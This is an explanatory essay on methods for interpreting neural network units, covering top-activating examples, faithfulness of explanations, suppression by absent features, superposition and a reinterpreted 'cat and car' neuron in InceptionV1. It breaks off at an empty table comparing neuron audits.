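# Using explanation methods to find out what neural networks respond to, and how those explanations mislead

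## Asking what a network responds to

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the layout of the layers. Training then sets the strengths of the connections between layers, often many millions of them, by adjusting them gradually until the outputs are right on a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down what any part of the finished network is for, so researchers who want to know have to find out afterwards. One way is to run many inputs through the network and record which of them make a given part respond.

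A unit is the part of the network under study, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The simplest kind of unit is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Because activations come in degrees, researchers can vary the input and track how the activation rises and falls, as an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out. In an image network, a channel is one neuron repeated at every position in the picture, so it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern appears. A unit can also be an output of the network, such as the score for "cat", or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons.

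An input feature is a property of the input, such as a pointed outline, a word or a faint texture, whether or not people have a name for it. The longer term avoids confusion, because researchers who study the internals of networks also use "feature" for a neuron, a direction or a component of a larger circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this loose usage to a disagreement about the right level of a network to analyse.

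### The question in neurophysiology

Neurophysiologists faced the same problem with brains long before anyone faced it with networks. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to record from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Their equipment projected small spots of light onto the retina, but the cells hardly reacted. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that they had spent three or four hours on one cell without success when they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot on it, and the cell fired in a rapid burst. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of orientations.

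Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959) already used the word "unit". They observed forty-five cells for between two and nine hours each. One cell fired every time an upright slit of light crossed its part of the visual field, but did not respond when they turned the slit on its side and moved it up and down. They probed the same cell with small spots and found that light excited it in a central region and inhibited it in the regions on either side. An upright slit could fall on the exciting region alone, whereas a horizontal one covered a little of that region and more of the inhibiting ones, so the effects cancelled. A large round spot over the whole area failed to make the cell fire for the same reason. Unlike a list of effective stimuli, this explanation let Hubel and Wiesel work out the response to a stimulus they had not yet tried.

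Nearly half a century later, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used the same kind of recording in eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Of the 993 units recorded, 132 responded to at least one of the pictures the patients saw. One patient saw 87 pictures, and a unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and hardly at all for the others. In another patient, a unit fired for images that had no shape or colour common to them all: photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and the letters of her name.

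The result seemed to revive the idea of the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that this idea recurs in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues did not draw that conclusion, for reasons that apply to any unit of any kind. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object. A session of about half an hour could also cover only a tiny portion of all possible pictures. If such a short search finds a picture that drives a cell, the cell probably responds to other things too, because finding the only one would be a remarkable coincidence. They were right to be careful, since the "Jennifer Aniston" cell also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help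 Us Understand Cognition*.

A limited set of pictures can also make a selective cell look unresponsive. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It adds that any of the silent units might have responded too if the experimenters had shown the right concept.

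Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles. An experimenter can run millions of inputs, read every activation and alter any connection. In 2021 OpenAI reported a neuron in its vision system CLIP that responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and compared it with the Halle Berry cell. Neuroscientists now borrow methods from machine learning in turn. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies automated description methods to neurons in the monkey visual system, and other experimenters drive real brain cells with computer-synthesised images.

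### A unit small enough to work out by hand

Real units are hard to reason about because nobody knows the right answer in advance. It helps to have an invented one for which the answer is plain. Let *p* be 1 if a picture contains a pointed outline and 0 if it does not, and let *f* be 1 if it contains fur and 0 if it does not. The unit computes

activation = max(0, 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1).

The "max" replaces a negative result with zero. Four pictures give these values:

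| Picture | *p* | *f* | 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry cat | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Front of a car | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Furry, round-faced dog | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Snail | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A pointed outline is enough to activate the unit. Fur alone never activates it, and adds only 0.2 to the activation when the outline is already pointed. The unit roughly resembles a real neuron that fired for cats and cars.

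An observer who does not have the formula, and whose collection holds only cats and snails, sees an activation of 1.2 for every cat and 0 for every snail. Cats have fur and snails do not, so the observer writes down "fur detector", and nothing in the collection contradicts it. Ten thousand more cats and snails would not help, because fur and pointed outlines always occur together in these pictures. One picture of a hairless cat or a round-faced dog would reveal the mistake, because each has only one of the two features. An observer who has all four pictures can still make the same mistake by looking only at the one with the highest activation, which is the furry cat.

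In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert synthesised an image that strongly activated one neuron in the image network GoogLeNet. The image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images designed to differ from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their description of what the neuron responds to, from a dog's head to fur texture. The training photographs that activated the neuron broadly fit this description, but one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

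### Two questions and three claims

The question "Why did it respond?" can be about which inputs excite a unit in general, which is what Hubel and Wiesel were asking, or about which part of a particular photograph produced a particular output. *Feature Visualization* calls the search for inputs that excite a unit "feature visualization", and the study of which part of an example is responsible for a response "attribution". The invented unit responds in general to pointed outlines, and slightly more strongly if there is also fur. Its response to the car comes from the outline alone, as there is no fur in the picture. Its response to the cat comes mostly from the outline, because removing the outline lowers the activation from 1.2 to 0, while removing the fur lowers it only to 1.0.

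Answers to either question tend to go beyond the evidence. Suppose the observer of cats and snails concludes, "This unit detects fur, so the network recognises cats by their fur." That sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The observer is right that the unit responds to something that appears with fur in the pictures examined. Pictures with fur gave high activations, and pictures without it gave none.

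Another is that "fur" is the right description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests descriptions by requiring that a neuron activate on all the inputs the description covers and on no others. A description fails if the unit doesn't respond to something the description covers, such as the round-faced dog, or responds to something it doesn't cover, such as the car. "Fur" fails in both ways. "Pointed outline" passes on all four pictures, though it leaves out the extra 0.2, which could matter for some purposes. The observer's label was still a reasonable hypothesis. Explainable Intelligent Systems compares such work to exploratory analysis in psychology, which suggests hypotheses but does not count as a test of them.

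Testing the remaining claim, that the network relies on fur, requires looking beyond the unit itself. Suppose the network computes its "cat" score from a hundred units and gives this one a weight of zero. Even if the unit detected fur or pointed outlines flawlessly, its activation would not affect the score. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. The difference matters in practice because units with a clear preference are not reliably the important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings on image networks in which a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task, along with experiments in which changing some readily interpretable units did alter the network's output.

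To show that a network relies on something, experimenters have to change something and observe the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 as its standard. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal unit associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that unit and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have shown that the interpretation of the units was wrong.

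Researchers can also show that an internal state affects a model's choices while their description of that state remains in doubt. Šekrst and Geld discuss a method that translates a model's activations into English and back. In one trial, researchers changed the English text from a statement that even numbers earn a reward to a statement that they incur a penalty. When they converted this change back into activations, the model's choices shifted. The researchers took the text to express a belief of the model. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result links the internal state to the choice but doesn't establish what the state is. It could equally represent the task instructions or be only a disposition towards certain outputs. Their objection seems sound, since all three readings predict the same shift.

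### Plausible and faithful explanations

People will believe the fur explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

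They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need it. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

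Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will always differ from the model on some input. "Pointed outline" is not strictly faithful to the invented unit, yet few people would need anything better. It is harder to say what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process" but concede that the field has no standard definition of one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses a practical criterion, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. "Fur" does badly by this criterion, because it would lead the observer to expect no response to a hairless cat, when the invented unit would give 1.0. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that some other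 criteria rank the same explanations differently, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Reliance is a narrower notion and easier to test. A model relies on an input feature if its output depends on that feature, which an experimenter can show by changing the feature and observing the output. A model's reason for an output is an input feature that the model relies on to produce it. Calling the feature a reason doesn't imply that the model deliberates. In this sense, a thermostat's reason for switching on the heating is the temperature.

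### What researchers hope to learn

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives three motives for explaining what networks do: confidence about their behaviour in the real world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. Confidence about a network's behaviour requires knowing which features it uses. A network that recognises cats by their outline and one that recognises them by their fur can score the same on a test set of cats and snails, but only the one that uses outlines will recognise a hairless cat.

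The same knowledge lets developers catch features that a model should not be using. In CLIP, OpenAI found a neuron for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and suggested that such inspection could reveal harmful associations in advance. The fault may also originate in the training data. Šekrst and Geld recount how early versions of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched to another language with English-speaking users. Readable descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating such a user as Russian, which led the developers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The descriptions did not have to be right in every detail, since the developers could inspect the data themselves.

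Scientists also hope to learn from a successful model about the world its data describe. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) explains why this takes more than a faithful explanation. Two models may track a phenomenon equally well, one because its internal structure mirrors the phenomenon's and the other through a different structure. A faithful explanation of either describes the model, so a scientist who has only that explanation and the model's record of success cannot tell which kind of model she has. If a network separates cats from snails by their outlines, she can conclude that outlines distinguish the cats from the snails in her pictures, but she would have to study the animals to find out whether outlines matter to the biology of either.

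## Looking up the strongest examples

Many studies of a unit begin by searching for the inputs that activate it most. The researcher runs a collection of inputs, for instance a hundred thousand photographs, through the network and records the unit's activation for each one. A program sorts the inputs from highest activation to lowest. The researcher then looks at the first *k*, often ten or twenty, called the unit's top examples, and guesses what they have in common. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, calls this perhaps the simplest way to use a dataset to characterise a neuron, and *DeepEverest* (2021) describes it as widely used.

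The researcher first has to decide what counts as one item. Since a channel has an activation at every position in a picture, the researcher can rank whole pictures by their average or largest activation, or cut the pictures into patches and rank those. A neuron in a language model has an activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

The method is popular partly because it needs only the activations. Synthesising an input usually requires gradients, which measure how the activation would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A search also returns only real inputs, such as photographs or sentences, and one pass through the collection serves every unit in the network. OpenAI published a catalogue with top examples for every neuron in one version of CLIP. The pass can be slow, however. *DeepEverest* reports that a related search, for the images most similar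 to a given one, took more than two minutes for only 10,000 images when the program had stored no activations beforehand.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined fifty neurons from a late layer of CLIP, using top examples, synthesised images and pictures of words. They judged 76% of the neurons interpretable, meaning only that people could find a common theme in what each neuron responded to. They judged another 18% polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several seemingly unrelated things. Because they sampled only fifty neurons, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere between 64% and 88%.

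### Features that occur together

The invented unit, max(0, 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1), looked like a fur detector in a collection where every cat had both a pointed outline (*p*) and fur (*f*). Adding hairless cats may not correct the mistake if the observer looks only at the strongest examples. Suppose the collection holds 900 furry cats, 100 hairless cats and 1,000 snails. Each hairless cat gives an activation of 1.0 and each furry cat 1.2. Fur adds only 0.2, but that is enough to put furry cats in the first 900 places, so an observer who inspects the top twenty sees only furry cats.

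The same ambiguity arises with real photographs. La Rosa and colleagues, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), ask how to tell a neuron that recognises planes from one that recognises planes in the sky. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 whose strongest examples included many clocks. A clock face has a curved edge, so the neuron could have been responding to either clocks or curves. To separate the two, they drew simple curves without clocks, varying the orientation and the tightness of the bend. Some of the drawings excited the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, which would be hard to explain if it needed a clock.

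In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in language models that picked out the names of athletes in a particular sport. They then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the model's vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to words about the sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A list of people's names could not have revealed this, because it doesn't include words like "rink" or the names of Canadian cities.

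### One neuron in four collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how far an interpretation can depend on the collection. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers at its final layer, and they treated each of these numbers as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the unaltered model. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

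Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret from the Quora questions, where its top examples were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the Wikipedia passages, its top examples began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who used only one of these collections would have seen a consistent list and had no reason to doubt it.

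To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained either the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a combination of all 768 numbers with random weights), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw.

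| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random draws seldom produced patterns, so the ones in the top examples were mostly real. But neurons did no better than random directions, so a clear pattern didn't show that a neuron had a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the collection, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

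Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron or a random direction is an arrow through that space. The top examples are the points furthest along the arrow. Sentences from the four collections formed separate clusters, which a simple classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. The furthest points in the Quora cluster can therefore be far from the furthest points in the novels cluster, so the top examples from the two collections need not resemble each other.

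This explains why the lists differ, but not why each one is coherent. To explain the coherence, they point out that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the edge of a cluster is likely to hold sentences on one subject, whichever direction leads there. To support this, they compared the distances among a direction's top examples with the distances from each example to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two sets of distances overlapped more than twice as much for directions with a pattern as for directions without one. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another found 1.6, so the patterns reported depended partly on the annotator.

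A few odd sentences also appeared on many lists. One, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was a top example 56 times. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so such outliers cannot be the whole cause.

The directions in BERT still carry some meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. In the Quora questions, about 28% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the bands, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Some meanings therefore carry over from one dataset to another, but a list of ten sentences doesn't reveal which. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

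The equal results for neurons and random directions in the BERT study may not hold elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there is no particular reason for individual numbers in a layer like the one used in that study to line up with features. They expect more from neurons deeper inside each layer, where the network applies a function to each number separately. But the strongest examples there also depended on the collection of text searched. One such neuron, in a language model with 70 million parameters, responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they searched 10 billion tokens of text instead of 300 million, sixteen of the top twenty examples were German words starting with "Schönhe". A larger collection contains more rare inputs with extreme activations, and these can displace all the other examples from the list.

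### Below the strongest activations

Ranking images by activation produces top examples even for a neuron with no real preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore compares each top example's activation with the neuron's median. Some of the highest-ranked images have activations that are low relative to the median, a sign that the neuron has no clear preference.

A larger problem is that twenty examples out of a million are little evidence about the rest. Researchers can instead divide the range of activations into intervals and draw inputs at random from each. If the invented unit's collection also contains cars and round-faced dogs, an observer who takes ten pictures from each activation level will find furry cats at 1.2, a mixture of hairless cats and cars at 1.0, and dogs and snails at 0. "Fur" no longer explains the activations, so the observer has to look for something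 that hairless cats and cars have in common.

Sampling of this kind sometimes confirms the first impression. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for the curve neuron, without seeing the activations. Images with a clear curve in the right orientation activated the neuron most strongly, flatter or slightly rotated curves activated it less, and images without curves gave activations near zero. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a similar pattern for a Donald Trump neuron in CLIP. Over 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people close to him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly, so the label "Trump" fits its strongest activations but is too narrow for its full range.

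In other cases, a neuron's weaker activations come from something quite different. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron whose top examples show snow but whose weaker activations come mostly from dogs, which a method that describes only the top examples would miss. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applied an automatic labelling method to 100 units of an image network. The mix of labels changed as the cut-off widened from the top 0.5% of activations to the top half.

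Such a change is easy to overinterpret. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that descriptions of neurons fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but were only slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. The paper acknowledges that this is partly because the collection contains too few matching images. If a collection of 50,000 images contains 50 snowploughs, the top 1% has 500 places, so even for a perfect snowplough detector, 450 of them must go to other images.

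Researchers also have to decide how much weak activations matter. The curve neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations were faint, so its strong responses to curves make up very little of its activity when counted by frequency. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to weight activations by size as well as frequency, as an estimate of how much they affect later layers. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. They have some evidence for the labelling errors, because a closer analysis of many of those images found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, 55% is much lower than the strongest examples alone would suggest.

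Random sampling has its own weakness, since it seldom includes rare inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that separated the titles of scientific papers from other text almost perfectly in their test. When they counted its activations in the raw text, fewer than half came from titles, and the rest came from section headings. Headings are so uncommon that they had barely affected the test score.

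### Neurons that respond to an absence

The strongest examples do not show what suppresses a unit. Take another invented unit, max(0, 2*p* − 3*w* − 1), where *w* is 1 if the picture contains wheels. A cat gives 1. A car has a pointed outline too, but its wheels bring the sum down to −2. The top examples would all be cats or other pointed things without wheels, and nobody could tell from them that the absence of wheels mattered. The activations do not show it either. A snail has neither a pointed outline nor wheels, so its sum is −1, and the unit turns both negative sums into 0. The car therefore gets the same activation as the snail, even though its wheels suppress the unit.

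*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies such cases in image networks. By its definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. To find candidates, the researchers look for the image patches that give a neuron its lowest values before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. They also use attribution differently, computing scores for "Border Collie" on photographs of other things and looking for parts that count against it. Scores computed on a photograph of a Border Collie cannot mark a feature of another breed, because the photograph doesn't contain one.

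They first tried this on a small network they had built by hand, modeled on a motion detector in the fly's visual system. One of its outputs responds to movement to the right and is suppressed by movement to the left. The top examples showed only the rightward movement, but the lowest-scoring examples showed the leftward movement that suppresses the output.

For networks trained on photographs, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the network VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the channel's lowest-scoring patches. They also tested patches chosen by an earlier method that describes neurons with expressions containing "not", and these lowered the activation no more than random patches did. "Not water" can mean only that the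 neuron is inactive where there is water, not that adding water would suppress it.

Statistically significant suppression appeared in all 512 channels of VGG-19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50. The researchers chose the patches for their low scores and defined suppression as any decrease, so almost any neuron with some negative connections would qualify. The features that caused the suppression are more informative than these counts. Channels that mattered for one class were often suppressed by features of similar classes, such as another breed of dog, which would help a network tell those classes apart. The published illustrations make this pattern look clearer than it is, because the researchers picked three patches by hand from the lowest eight for each channel, and the full sets were more mixed.

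They also tested whether suppression affects the network's answers. Pasting eight low-scoring patches around the edge of an image changed ResNet-50's answer in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, low-scoring patches changed the answer in 8.2% of cases and random patches in 3.5%. Suppression therefore affects the output, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

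Even a small effect of this kind can matter when developers try to remove a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch added, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising this too raised the figure to 43%. A developer who looked only for features present in the benign images would have thought the first penalty was enough.

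### From a list to a hypothesis

The Quora list for neuron 221 shows that, among those Quora questions, the ones that ask what a song means activate the neuron most. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is a hypothesis, because it also covers sentences outside that dataset. The researcher can test it by trying new collections, sampling weaker activations and looking for inputs that suppress the neuron. The list provides no evidence about whether BERT uses the neuron for anything.

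Even a hypothesis that passes these tests is hard to prove. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French text and almost inactive on other languages, but it also responds to French names in English sentences. To show that it detects only French, they would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions.

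## The neuron that fired for cats and cars

The image network InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, contains a neuron that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call it 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* published a synthesised image of what excites each channel in the network, including this one. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made the neuron famous in 2020 with the paper *Zoom In*. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, quotes their description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

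Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues saw nothing in common between cats and cars, so in their 2020 paper they called neuron 4e:55 polysemantic and took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions other neurons in image networks that respond to clusters as different as poetry and dice. Six years after the 2020 paper, Cammarata concluded that he and his co-authors had overlooked something simple.

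### Three features in two neurons

"Polysemantic" describes what an observer sees. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause, namely that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a network has to tell cats, cars and books apart but has only two neurons, A and B, in which to record what a picture contains. A cat activates A, a book activates B, and a car activates both. Three units in the next layer then work out the answer:

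| Picture contains | A | B | Cat: max(0, A − B) | Book: max(0, B − A) | Car: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A book | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A cat and a book | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer correctly identifies any object that appears alone, although there are three kinds of object and only two neurons. It fails on the last picture, where a cat lying next to a book produces the same activations as a car. This mistake matters little if cats and books seldom appear together.

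The saving grows quickly with the number of neurons. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, *n* neurons can hold only *n* features if each feature has a neuron to itself, but roughly exp(*C* × *n*) if features share neurons, where *C* depends on how much overlap is tolerable. If *C* were 0.01, 1,000 neurons could hold about 22,000 features and 2,000 neurons almost 500 million. Sharing works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so each feature can have its own direction and interfere only slightly with the rest.

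Neuron A in the example responds to cats and cars, as 4e:55 does, but the pairing is arbitrary. The network would have worked equally well if A had responded to cats and books. So if superposition explains 4e:55, there is no point in asking what cats and cars have in common.

Many researchers accepted that explanation and turned from reading neurons to training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed features. According to *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), reading neurons directly also fell out of favour because lists of neurons came without a stated threshold for inclusion and readings from one study did not carry over to the next. The paper also points out that the field gave up the advantages of direct reading, which needs no second network and identifies parts of the model that an experimenter can remove to find out what they do.

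The evidence for superposition was weaker than its influence suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still calls it a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they could have other causes. The success of methods that extract readable features does not prove it either, because these methods can find such features even without superposition.

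### The V shape

Cammarata withdrew his earlier interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026 on the website of his employer, the AI company Goodfire. He had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times, but this time he spent a few seconds wondering what one feature they might all share. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a corner. He concluded, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron".

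Other images support him. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table photographed at one corner excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the images that excite it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a snail's shell and a dobermann's face do not activate it.

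The pool table is hard to explain if the neuron merely stores "cat" and "car". Someone who favors superposition could add "pool table", "bullet train" and "flame" to the list of unrelated things it stores, but each addition makes a common cause more likely. The inhibition by round shapes also supports a common cause. The existence of a suppressor means little by itself, because Hesse and colleagues found that something suppresses almost every channel in the networks they studied. It is more telling that what suppresses 4e:55 is roughly the opposite of what excites it.

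If this neuron detects a V shape, the network can still tell a cat from a car by combining it with neurons that respond to, say, fur or metal. The car score in the invented example also combines two neurons, but neither activation describes anything about the picture until the next layer decodes the pair. The V neuron's activation would describe the picture by itself. Cammarata has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that he similarly describes as detectors of a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He recommends trying to describe a puzzling neuron without using groups of nouns.

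He also withdrew the other main piece of evidence in the 2020 paper. In 2019 he and Olah had found a car neuron that seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing information about the car in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. The hypothesis depends on this recovery. In the invented example, A and B would be useless for recognising cars without the unit that computes A + B − 1. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in InceptionV1 recovers the car from the dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the form the hypothesis requires.

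### Neurons that branch

A shared shape cannot explain every strange neuron. Cammarata proposes that much of the rest comes from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one kind of input and, as training continues, comes to detect related inputs, then inputs related to those. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself". The idea had already appeared in a little-noticed part of the 2021 study of CLIP, which he co-authored.

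Superposition and recursive generalisation both allow a neuron to respond to several things. Under superposition, a neuron groups features that rarely occur together, so that they don't interfere, while under recursive generalisation it groups features that the network treats as similar. If recursive generalisation is the explanation, the intermediate steps should be visible during training. To check this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He says that they expanded to respond to similar features, not arbitrary ones.

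The two hypotheses also predict different things about smaller networks. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. He puts the share at 99–100% after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This is good evidence that a capable image network doesn't need many neurons that respond to unrelated things, but weaker evidence about why the original was hard to interpret, because the changes may have removed superposition along with whatever else was wrong.

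thezvi quotes the case of a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into what looks like a random string of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr". This connection is more convincing than the V shape, because he couldn't read the encoded strings beforehand and so couldn't have chosen "pr" to suit them, whereas he had all the pictures in front of him when he thought of the V.

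### Counting neurons with one job

The essay became famous more for its numbers than for one neuron. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Activations in models like this one can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the audit counts the two ends separately. A neuron that responded to one topic with positive values and to an unrelated topic with negative ones could therefore count as two poles with one job each.

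He used AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. According to Hindustan Times, about 70% had just one main meaning. Chance would move that figure by only about four percentage points either way, but it could move much further depending on what counts as one meaning.

Many readers compared these figures with one from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the project counted a neuron as a success if a short description accounted for more than half of the variance in its activation. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) met that standard.

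| Audit | Model | Counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
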